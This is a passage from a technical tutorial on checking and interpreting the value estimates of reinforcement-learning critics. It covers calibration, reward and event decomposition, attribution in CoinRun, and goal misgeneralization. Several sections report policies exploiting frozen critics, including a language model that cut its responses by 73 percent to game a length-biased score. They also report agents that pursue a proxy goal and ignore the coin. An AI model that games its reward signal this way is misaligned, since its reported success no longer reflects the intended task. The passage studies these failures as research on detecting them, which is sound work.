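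A game critic could get a high AUC in the same way, by recognising easy levels. The analyst should therefore also compare states within a level. If the critic's ranking within levels is near chance, a study of which features raise its estimate may find only those that identify the level, and the critic would be a poor subject for tests of what it represents about keys, enemies or tools.

The outputs also could not be used as probabilities, even though their ranking was good. Across the nine checkpoints, the cut-off that best separated successes from failures ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, and no probability can exceed 1. A rise in the raw estimate between checkpoints may therefore reflect a change of scale. Anyone comparing a critic's response to the same state across training should first calibrate each checkpoint separately.

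### Targets that contain the critic's own estimates

Many PPO programs report explained variance during training, but they usually calculate it against the critic's training targets. Unless λ is 1, those targets combine observed rewards with the critic's own estimates for later states, so the critic can match the targets closely even when both its estimates and the targets are wrong.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, trained agents to control simulated walking robots using PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. On held-out data, the critics matched their targets with little error, but their estimates of the true value were off by about 50 percent. On the training data, the error against actual returns was also small, so the Monte Carlo check needs new episodes.

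Ilyas and colleagues then tested how much this inaccuracy mattered for learning. They fitted a much better value function to 5 million state-action pairs from the current policy and used it as the baseline in place of the agent's critic. Policy updates calculated from separate samples agreed far more closely with this baseline than with the original critic. The inaccurate critic was still useful, since agents trained without any baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic is accurate. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the figure of 50 percent may not apply to larger critics.

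Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported a more extreme contrast. A language model attempts a task, writes down what it learned and edits a list of tips for its next attempt. One method they compared used PPO to train all three activities on the reward from the next attempt, with a critic to assign credit. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the test reward reached 0.66 before the training reward fell below 0.05. On two benchmarks with longer tasks, the test reward fell to nearly zero, from 0.21 for operating apps and 0.08 for fixing software bugs. Late in every run, after the collapse, the critic's explained variance on the training data was above 0.95.

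Kim and colleagues conclude that a poorly fitted critic does not explain the collapse, but explained variance on training data is weak support for this. They used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. If the targets were the usual sum of the old estimate and the advantage, a reward arriving 100 tokens later had a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, in the target. Nearly everything else in the target came from the critic's own estimates for nearby tokens. A score of 0.95 against such targets may be weaker evidence of accuracy than the 0.55 that Li and colleagues measured against real outcomes.

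The critic may have been right. If an agent nearly always fails, the true value of every state is close to 0, and an accurate critic should output values close to 0. Sampling new continuations would distinguish the two cases. Kim and colleagues ran each method only once per benchmark, so it is unclear how often the pattern would recur.

Either case can make later tests misleading. If the critic's estimates are consistent with each other but not with the returns, the temporal-difference errors are small, so a search for sudden jumps within an episode would find little, even where the estimates are badly wrong. If the critic is accurate about a failing agent, its estimates are sound but easy to misread. Its response to a diamond might disappear between two checkpoints because the agent has stopped mining diamonds, and an analyst who didn't check the returns could mistake this for lost knowledge.

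### When the policy exploits the critic

A critic that passes every check on the states one policy visits can still fail once the policy changes. Training can move the policy towards states whose value the critic overestimates, and the estimates then rise even though the actual returns do not.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes a language model that writes all parts of an answer together, turning random noise into text over many steps. A critic estimates from the unfinished answer the probability that a checking program will accept the final version. Training then adjusts the model directly to raise the critic's estimate, so it depends much more on the critic's accuracy than PPO does.

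One of the tasks was Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Before this training began, the critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes. Among several answers to the same puzzle, the one with the highest estimate was correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a random choice.

Han and colleagues then kept the critic frozen while they trained the model. Accuracy improved at first. At iteration 250, 78 percent of the answers in the training batch were correct, but the critic's average estimate was already too high at about 3 logits (the logarithm of the odds), or a probability of about 95 percent. By iteration 1,500, none of the answers were correct, yet the average estimate had passed 80 logits, a probability of almost 1.

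Retraining the critic's final layers on fresh answers after every update to the model prevented the collapse, but starting with a better frozen critic did not. Accuracy on new puzzles ended at 57.5 percent with retraining and 0.5 percent with the frozen critic.

Exploitation shows up as an average estimate that rises on the current policy's states while the average return stays level or falls. Rerunning the original test on the original states would give the same result, because the frozen critic has not changed. Ranking measures can also miss exploitation. If all the estimates rise together, the AUC stays the same, and once every answer fails, there are no successes to rank. Han and colleagues checked the AUC on the newest 256 states every ten iterations, but they describe a good score only as a sign that a necessary condition holds.

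A critic's accuracy on a fixed policy also did not predict how useful it would be for training. Han and colleagues compared a critic that makes one prediction for the whole answer with one that makes a prediction at every position and averages them. The two were equally accurate on the same states, but training with the averaging critic led to 58.2 percent accuracy on Game24, compared with 51.2 percent for the single-prediction critic.

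A policy can exploit a simple error in the critic. Li and colleagues trained a critic that gave lower scores to longer solutions even when the problem and the correctness of the answer were the same, with a correlation of −0.43 between score and length. When they froze the critic and used its raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73 percent within 100 steps and in effect stopped reasoning. Subtracting the average effect of length and converting the score to pass or fail removed this incentive, and three runs with the corrected reward remained stable for more than 300 steps.

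In ordinary PPO the environment still supplies the reward and the critic keeps learning from new data, so exploitation on this scale is less likely. The check is still necessary, because most explanations of a critic's estimates are undermined if the critic is being exploited. Attribution would correctly identify the features that raised the estimate, but those would be the features that cause the critic's error. A linear probe could recover the estimate perfectly from the hidden activations even if the estimate had no relation to return. Length bias is a particular problem in studies of single episodes, where a steady decline in the estimate could be mistaken for a response to events. Comparing episodes of different lengths with the same outcome would reveal the bias.

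### Rare states and unseen levels

An average error over the states a policy visits mostly reflects the common states. Suppose 1 percent of states have a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 0. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has an average absolute error of 0.1, but it is wrong in every state whose value isn't 0. Its explained variance is 0, which is one reason to report explained variance along with average error.

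Kumar and colleagues found an error of this kind in their auction experiment. Each episode consists of five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. A winning agent pays its bid at once but receives the value of what it won only at the end of the episode. In several runs, the agent learned to bid profitably but then started bidding too little to win anything. Kumar and colleagues examined one such run shortly before it stopped earning reward.

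The test used a state with two auctions left, in which the agent had already won once and each win was worth 10 at the end. It varied the current bid and compared each bid's Monte Carlo value with the value implied by the critic, which is the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state.

| Current bid | Monte Carlo value | Value implied by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 (loses) | About 10 | About 0 |
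| Just above 5 (wins) | About 15 | About −5 |

If the agent loses, it still collects 10 for its earlier win. If it wins, it pays about 5 and collects 20. The critic estimated a value of 0.00085 after a loss, but the 50,000 continuations averaged 10.013. The −5 in the table is the price of the winning bid, because the critic added almost nothing for the payment still to come. The critic therefore ranked losing above winning, which is the wrong order, and its errors pushed the policy towards losing bids.

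The figure of 10.013 suggests a possible cause. Only the last 0.013 can come from the final auction. A win there at a bid just above 5 adds about 5, so the policy must have won it only about once in 400 attempts. If the policy won earlier auctions as rarely, hardly any episodes included a win, and 0 was the correct estimate for almost every state the critic trained on. This is a single state in one run, so it cannot show how common such reversals are.

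Without the Monte Carlo check, an analyst could easily misread this critic. Changing the bid from losing to winning lowers the implied value, so the critic seems to have wrongly learned that winning is bad. The actual fault is a missing delayed payment. A test based on an expected ordering would correctly detect the failure but not its cause.

To cover rare states, the analyst can let random actions, an older checkpoint or a human player control the start of an episode and then hand over to the frozen policy. Errors in these states belong in a separate report, because the common states would dominate an average. The mathematics experiment shows how much a critic's reliability can depend on the kind of state. When Li and colleagues set the solution limit at 5,120 tokens or more, about 89 percent of the solutions accepted by the critic's pass-or-fail score were correct. With a limit of 1,024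 tokens, fewer than 1 percent of solutions finished, and only 21 percent of the accepted ones were correct. Part of that drop occurred because few of the short solutions were correct to begin with.

The analyst should repeat the whole procedure, including the continuations, on levels that played no part in training, because a network can memorise its training levels, as agents have done in the platform game CoinRun. The old returns can't be reused, because the policy often plays worse on new levels, which lowers the true values. If the estimates fall by the same amount, the critic has generalised even though the policy has not. If they stay high, or if the ranking within each level drops to chance, correct responses on the training levels may come from memory, and tests of whether the critic has learned the rules should use only new levels.

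The policy may rarely or never reach states that an analyst has edited by hand, but the Monte Carlo check still works if the simulator can load them. In Crafter, the analyst could add an iron pickaxe to the agent's inventory, run the policy from the original and edited states, and compare the change in return with the change in the critic's estimate.

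## Separating when and from what the agent expects reward

Even an accurate value estimate does not show which rewards it includes or when they should arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can take one of two paths. The lower path has four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone collects on successive steps. The upper path ends in a treasure chest worth 4 points, which takes as long to reach as the last coin. With γ = 0.95, the two action values are:

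Down (coins): 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52

Up (chest): 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26

Nobody could tell from these two numbers that one path pays steadily and the other pays only at the end.

A Crafter critic's response to a diamond is ambiguous in the same way. If the agent does not yet have a pickaxe but may mine the diamond 50 steps later, the critic can correctly add about 0.30 to its estimate. A critic would also add 0.30 if it ignored whether the agent had a pickaxe and had learned to associate every diamond with a 31 percent chance of reward three steps later. A forecast of when the reward will come would distinguish the two cases.

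### One output for each future reward

Towers and colleagues call their method temporal reward decomposition. It replaces the network's single value for each action with N + 1 numbers. The first N are the discounted rewards expected on each of the next N steps, and the last is a remainder that covers everything later. For N = 3, the outputs are:

( E[rₜ], γ E[rₜ₊₁], γ² E[rₜ₊₂], E[γ³ rₜ₊₃ + γ⁴ rₜ₊₄ + …] )

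These numbers add up to Q(s, a) because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the rewards depend on one another. The proof takes the first reward out of the expected return and repeats this N times, and the expected sum of the rewards still left is the remainder. The same proof works for V. The individual numbers can't be recovered from Q alone, however, because different sets of numbers can have the same sum.

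A training loss that compares only sums would not penalize outputs of (3.52, 0, 0, 0) for the coin path, because their sum is correct. Towers and colleagues tried such a loss and found that the network did not learn the right split. They therefore give each output its own target, which they build from the outputs for the next state.

Suppose N = 3 and the drone has just made its first move along the coin path, for a reward of 0. Four coins now lie ahead, so the correct outputs for the next state are (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86). Multiplying by γ gives (0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81). The first three numbers then each move one place later, because a reward two steps from the next state is three steps from the current one. The third number moves past the last single step, so it is added to the remainder, giving 0.86 + 0.81 = 1.67. The observed reward of 0 goes in the first place. The target is therefore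 (0, 0.95, 0.90, 1.67), which adds up to 3.52. The loss is the average squared difference between each output and its target.

One output per step is impractical when rewards are hundreds of steps away, so the method can group w steps into each output. With N = 2 and w = 2, the outputs are (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) for the coin path and (0, 0, 3.26) for the chest path. Training then uses the state w steps later and a discount of γʷ. Twelve outputs of five steps each would cover a diamond 50 steps away, but they wouldn't show the exact step at which the agent expects to reach it.

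### Timing in Atari games

Towers and colleagues added these outputs to agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. They used an existing deep Q-network for each game as a teacher. They trained each new network for 1 million steps on the teacher's stored experience and 4 million steps in the game, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's choices. They ran each setting of N and w three times, and the new agents approached their teachers' scores in every setting. In one run with N = 25, the new agent scored 399 in Breakout (the teacher scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433). Training was about 10 percent slower than for an ordinary deep Q-network.

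They then used agents with N = 40 to study three things, the first of which was timing. In the states they examined, the Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps and the Breakout agent about every 15. Each reward in these games is clipped to 0 or 1, so dividing out the discount turns an expected reward into a probability. In one Space Invaders state, the probability was high at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the prediction for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. These probabilities apply to each step separately, so a probability of 0.5 on two neighbouring steps could mean one certain reward at an uncertain time, or an even chance of two rewards or none.

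They also used a saliency method, which highlights the pixels that most influence an output, to see which parts of the screen mattered at different delays. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for a reward one step ahead, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps ahead.

Finally, they compared actions by subtracting one action's outputs from another's. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference between firing and waiting spiked once in each direction and then settled near zero. Firing at once brought a reward slightly sooner but gave no lasting advantage. The two action values alone would have shown a small preference for firing but not the reason for it.

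Towers and colleagues compared the new agents' total values with those of the teachers and found them close, especially with w = 1. They judged the timings by whether they fit the game, for example the fact that the player can shoot aliens only at intervals. A stricter test would run the Monte Carlo check separately for each delay. Even accurate timing is limited evidence that a network has learned the rules, since it could have learned when rewards usually follow familiar screens. It would be better evidence if moving the Breakout ball further from the bricks delayed the predicted reward by the extra travel time.

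### Splitting value by the source of reward

A critic for Crafter could have one output for each achievement and one for changes in health. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) trained Q-learning agents with a similar split in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The agent learns a separate action value for each source of reward and chooses the action with the highest total.

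All the parts must assume the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues train the value for source c towards:

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in s′

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, computes each part of the value as if the agent will take the best action for that part's source of reward. In a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, never fetching the gold or the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. After any other move, the gold value still included gold that the agent could fetch later and the treasure value still included the treasure, so the total was higher for moves that didn't take the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared both methods with the exact values for this grid. The errors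 of their own method fell almost to zero, while those of the hybrid architecture stayed large. They also proved that their method converges to the correct parts when each state has its own table entry.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, each comparison between two actions was reduced to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action gains 5, 3 and 1 from three sources and loses 4 from another, the gain of 5 is enough. Near the ground, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad, although one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most there. The agent landed well, but its values mostly reflected these shaping rewards, which the designers had added to speed up training.

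MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the method to actor-critic agents in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). A simple version performed worse than the standard algorithm. After they changed how it combined its two critics and handled conflicts between the parts during training, it matched or slightly exceeded the standard algorithm overall on eight control tasks.

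They also compared each part with the rewards that followed, which can expose errors that cancel in the total. In Lunar Lander, the part for a successful landing stopped changing after touchdown, although the landing reward was still getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving that reward, and the observation doesn't change during the wait, so the critic had no information about how much time had passed. Adding a timer to the observation improved the predictions. The part for crashing sometimes rose above zero, which can't be correct because crashing only gives penalties.

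A source of reward can make up a large part of the value without affecting behaviour. If every action leads to the same fuel penalty, the penalty lowers all the action values equally and has no effect on the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a source's influence by removing it from the total and recording how much the direction of the policy's next improvement changes. This measure needs action values. A PPO critic could have one state value per source, but these would not show how each source's value depends on the action.

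### Predicting events as well as rewards

A forecast of diamond rewards alone would not show whether a network predicts that the agent will make an iron pickaxe first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) introduced temporal policy decomposition, which can predict, for each future step, any outcome the analyst defines. If the outcome is an event, the prediction is the probability that it happens on that step.

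The method learns a value Q_h for every horizon h, which is the expected discounted sum of outcomes over the first h steps. The expected outcome exactly h steps ahead is then the difference between neighbouring horizons, with the discount removed:

O_h = ( Q_{h+1} − Q_h ) / γʰ

The training target for each horizon uses only the next shorter horizon. The method is also off-policy, so it can cover actions the agent would not choose.

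Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 percent chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a likely pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they showed refuelling first, and pickup and drop-off only from step 18. Even with 10 units, they included some chance of refuelling, because the taxi turns back if it meets traffic early. The predictions changed with fuel as the rules require, but most of the change came from the policy switching to refuelling first when fuel drops from 10 units to 9.

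Ruggeri and colleagues could compare the predictions with exact probabilities because the environment was small. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, but some individual predictions were far off. Averaged over ten runs, the largest error for each event was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and reached 0.78 for other actions. Most errors were underestimates, because the values started at zero and errors at short horizons carried over to longer ones. Ruggeri and colleagues used only tables, so these error rates may not apply to neural networks.

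### The spread of returns

Distributional value functions predict how likely each possible return is. One such method, C51, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) describes, outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced returns. The average of that distribution is the usual Q. Three futures that all have a value of 0.72 at γ = 0.9 show how this differs from a split by time:

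| Future | Discounted reward expected now, then next step | Possible returns |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of 1, one step later | 0, then 0.72 | 0.9 (80 percent) or 0 (20 percent) |
| Certain 0.8, one step later | 0, then 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Certain 0.72 at once | 0.72, then 0 | 0.72 |

The first two futures look the same when split by time, and the last two have the same distribution of returns. A network that outputs a histogram may not show the spread of returns. For example, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of C51 with training targets that leave out the full distribution at the next state. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the size and timing of rewards together.

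Values at several discount factors also contain information about when rewards will arrive. At γ = 0.5, the drone's coins are worth 0.94 and the chest 0.25. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) shows how to recover the timing of rewards from values at many discount rates, though less precisely for rewards further ahead.

### Whether the split describes the original critic

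All these methods add predictions that the original critic did not make. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that such additions are unavoidable in general. In their example, two routes from a starting state each lead to a reward of 2. The starting state's value is 2 whichever route the agent intends to take, so nobody can infer the route from that value.

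One method trains a second table alongside the action values, on the same experience. It stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, much like a successor representation. If both tables start at zero, multiplying these expected visits by the rewards gives exactly the agent's action values after every update. In a blackjack example, the agent had trained on a small, fixed set of hands and played poorly. Its second table overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped too early. Simulating the game would have shown only the real chance. The match is not exact for neural networks because they start from random weights.

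Whether the objection matters depends on which agent the analyst wants to explain. The agents that Towers and colleagues retrained choose actions by adding up their own outputs, so the split describes those agents' values exactly, but it may not describe their teachers' values. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) builds the predictions further into the agent. Its network first predicts quantities such as future fuel use, then calculates each action value from those predictions alone, but this method also explains only the new agent.

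Outputs added to an existing critic are most informatively tested in states where the critic is wrong. For example, the auction critic that Kumar and colleagues studied missed a delayed payment. Outputs trained on real rewards would correctly predict that payment, and so would misdescribe what the critic expects. In such states, the outputs should therefore add up to the critic's original estimate, and their total should change by the same amount as that estimate when the analyst edits a state. The analyst should also train the added outputs several times from different random weights. If the totals agree but the timings differ, matching the critic's total is not enough to determine the timing.

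An analyst with a simulator can also split the critic's estimate by time without training anything, by running the policy for n steps and averaging the critic's estimates V̂ of the states it reaches:

reward implied for the first n steps = V̂(sₜ) − γⁿ × average V̂(sₜ₊ₙ)

If the drone's critic is accurate, its estimate three steps along the coin path is 1.95, since two coins remain. Discounting that estimate and subtracting it from the starting estimate gives the implied reward for the first three steps, 3.52 − 0.95³ × 1.95 = 1.85, which matches the first two coins. The same calculation for the chest path gives 3.26 − 0.95³ × 3.80 = 0. If the added outputs split the reward differently between the first three steps and later ones, they are inconsistent with the critic's later estimates.

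Passing these tests would not prove that the critic represents timing, because it might calculate the total directly without forecasting individual rewards. Finding out requires changing the hidden activations. If an analyst could alter them so that the predicted chest came two steps later, the original critic's estimate should fall by about 10 percent if it uses that prediction, since 0.95² = 0.90.

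### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will reward come? | Temporal reward decomposition | Extra outputs and retraining | Gives an average for each step, not whole sequences |
| Which source will it come from? | Reward-source decomposition | A reward that divides into parts | No timing |
| Which events will come first? | Temporal policy decomposition | A predictor for each event | Tested only with tables |
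| How much could the return vary? | Distributional values | A different output and loss in training | No timing or source |
| What will this policy actually receive? | Repeated simulation | A simulator that can restore states | Describes the policy and environment, not the critic |

Separating the sources of reward is a good first choice for an agent that hasn't been trained yet, because the agent then acts on the parts and each one has a clear meaning. If the agent is already trained, simulation is easier to start with. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to split the action values of a trained water-tank controller by source and by time without retraining it. It simulated only the most probable future, so in a random environment an analyst should average over many simulated futures.

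An analyst could test whether a Crafter critic has learned that diamonds require an iron pickaxe by giving it a separate output for the diamond reward in each group of future steps. The predicted diamond reward should appear in the first few groups when the agent has the pickaxe, and move to later groups or disappear when it doesn't. The total across all rewards and groups should still match the original critic's estimate.

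## Finding which features raise or lower the estimate

An analyst who knows that most of a Crafter critic's estimate is diamond reward expected within ten steps still doesn't know whether the critic is responding to the diamond, the pickaxe or the colour of the surrounding rock. Attribution methods address this question by dividing an estimate among the inputs or hidden units that produced it. In 2020, researchers applied one such method to an agent that played the platform game CoinRun. Their study is still a good introduction to attribution, partly because other researchers later moved the coin and reached different conclusions about the same kind of agent.

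### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles in between kill the agent on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and an episode ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is almost unlimited.

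The 2020 team used PPO to train a network without memory for about 2 billion steps. The network takes in one 64×64-pixel image, in which two small squares in the corner show the agent's speed, and outputs a policy and a value estimate. If the coin counts as a reward of 1, the value is the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it takes with γ = 0.999.

### Dividing the estimate with integrated gradients

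A simple way to attribute a value estimate to hidden units is to multiply each unit's activation by the gradient, the slope of the estimate with respect to that activation. These attributions can add up to a misleading total. Suppose a critic for the diamond problem has two hidden units. Unit d is 1 if a diamond is in view, unit p is 1 if the agent holds a pickaxe, and the critic's estimate is d × p. When both units are 1, the estimate is 1 and both slopes are 1. The method therefore assigns 1 to each unit, for a total of 2, twice the estimate.

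The CoinRun team used integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path instead of measuring it at one point. Let a be the activations of a hidden layer for observation x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(a). The path starts with all activations at zero and scales them up together to their actual values. The attribution to unit i is:

attributionᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αa) dα

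In the diamond example, both units are at 0.5 halfway along the path, and both slopes are also 0.5. Each slope averages 0.5 over the whole path, so each unit receives 0.5 and the total is 1.

The attributions always add up to V(x) − F(0), the estimate minus the network's output when the layer's activations are all zero. When α rises by a small amount, each activation grows in proportion to aᵢ, so F changes by that small amount times the sum of each aᵢ multiplied by its slope. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change in F. In the CoinRun network, F(0) was roughly the same size as the average value, so a positive attribution raised the estimate relative to a typical moment and a negative one lowered it.

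### From hidden channels to objects

The team attributed value to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because they found the features in the other layers much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. To reduce the channels to a manageable number, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a table, with a column for each channel and a row for each position in each frame. The factorisation approximates every row as a sum of positive amounts of a few fixed combinations of channels. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the team put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

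Each combination was interpreted by looking at the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. With four combinations, the patches showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. These labels are approximate. For example, a coin feature also responded to the speed square in the corner when the agent was moving right at full speed.

The team gave each combination a colour and overlaid it on the video to show which objects raised or lowered the estimate at each step. They used this display to examine frames with unusually large advantage estimates, and found two errors in the value function. In one, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. In the other, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the grey-blue agent, crouching against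 a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. That frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution fell on the agent. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

### Removing a feature from the network

A label based on example images could be wrong, so the team tested two of the features by editing the network. If v is the combination of channels for buzzsaws, the edit changes the next layer's weights so that the layer acts as if it received a − v(v·a)/(v·v) instead of the activations a at each position. This removes only the part of the activations that lies along v. Because each combination consisted mostly of one channel, the edit was close to deleting that channel.

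The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

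Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws far more often and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. But the increase in failures was only about 39 percent of the increase caused by making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Further edits never raised that share above about 50 percent without damaging other skills. An attribution display can therefore identify a real feature and still miss much of what the network uses for the same purpose.

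These failure rates measure the policy's behavior, although the team found the features by attributing the value estimate. The policy and value function share the edited layer, so the experiment confirms that the feature detects buzzsaws and that the policy depends on it. To test the value function the same way, an analyst could apply the edit only when computing the value, let the unedited policy play, and check whether the estimate still falls as the agent approaches a buzzsaw.

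### Why varied levels may matter

The team suspected that they could interpret the network only because the game levels it trained on varied so much. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable layer located objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the layers before and after that one were hard to interpret.

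To test the hypothesis, the researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two agents at each number. Two of the researchers then rated eight features from each agent on how consistently each feature picked out the same objects and whether its effect on value made sense. The table shows the ratings averaged over agents and raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
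|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its training levels. The interpretability ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 percent. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the smoothness of its value curves. The team described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

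In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, and the attributions fell on irrelevant background objects. The critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained. When an agent nearly always succeeds, its discounted return depends almost entirely on the time left, so such a critic could pass every accuracy check on its training levels without representing buzzsaws or coins.

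The hypothesis also suggests a limit on what this kind of study can find. CoinRun varies the positions of objects but not their behavior. If features become interpretable only where training varies, an analyst should expect to find features that represent objects more easily than features that represent rules in a network trained on CoinRun.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

Most attributions in the CoinRun network had the expected sign, but some did not. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The team's best guess was that correlations between features caused this, and they gave the coin and the long wall at the end of every level as an example of correlated features.

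Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall. Another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would be correct on every training level, because the coin and the wall always appear together. The wall's negative attribution in the second network would accurately describe the network's arithmetic, but it would not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

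If the wall appeared without the coin, the first network would raise its estimate by 1 point and the second would lower its estimate by 1. A third possible network, which adds 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin, would also be correct throughout training, even though the coin is the only source of reward.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on a newer version of CoinRun with the coin in its usual place by the wall at the end of the level, and then tested them on levels with the coin at a random location. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a separate replication. Agents sometimes touch the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent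 collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, so most of these successes were probably accidents.

The critic had also learned to rely on the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared its average estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped the gradient of the estimate with respect to each pixel, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This map suggested that the wall mattered, but the coin's small effect was clear only from comparing the estimates.

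A weak response to the coin may be correct, because a coin that the agent will jump over adds nothing to its return. The high estimate at the end wall is harder to justify, because an agent that has missed the coin and never turns back has an expected return of 0, however close it is to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. An explanation of a PPO agent's value estimate may therefore not explain its actions, even when the same network produces both.

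More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, agents went after it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with the coin's position varied across the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to find it anywhere.

The researchers who moved the coin also applied the 2020 team's attribution tools to their altered levels. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution, and no single feature seemed to detect coins wherever they were. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers also ran the 2020 team's published agent in the altered game, and it ignored the coin too.

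A member of the 2020 team praised the experiments but pointed out several problems with this use of the tools:

- The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, and the altered levels came from the newer version, which lacks the speed squares. The agent was therefore further from its training conditions than the experimenters had realised.
- The experimenters had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The old coin feature might still have contributed to the estimate, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it.
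- A lower attribution could mean that the coin activates the feature less, or that the feature has less influence on the value. These are faults in different parts of the network.
- The patches used to label a feature are its most extreme examples. A feature can give coins only a small weight and still have coins in most of those patches.

The second and third points suggest a better test. An analyst could identify the coin feature on ordinary levels, then measure the same feature's activation and attribution when the coin is moved. Until someone does this, the most likely interpretation is that the coin did raise the estimate on ordinary levels, but only in the surroundings where the network had always seen it. The background shape that activated the coin feature in 2020 was also next to a wall, which fits this interpretation.

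### Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to divide an estimate among the features of a state. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the estimate, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages add up to the full estimate minus the estimate with no features known.

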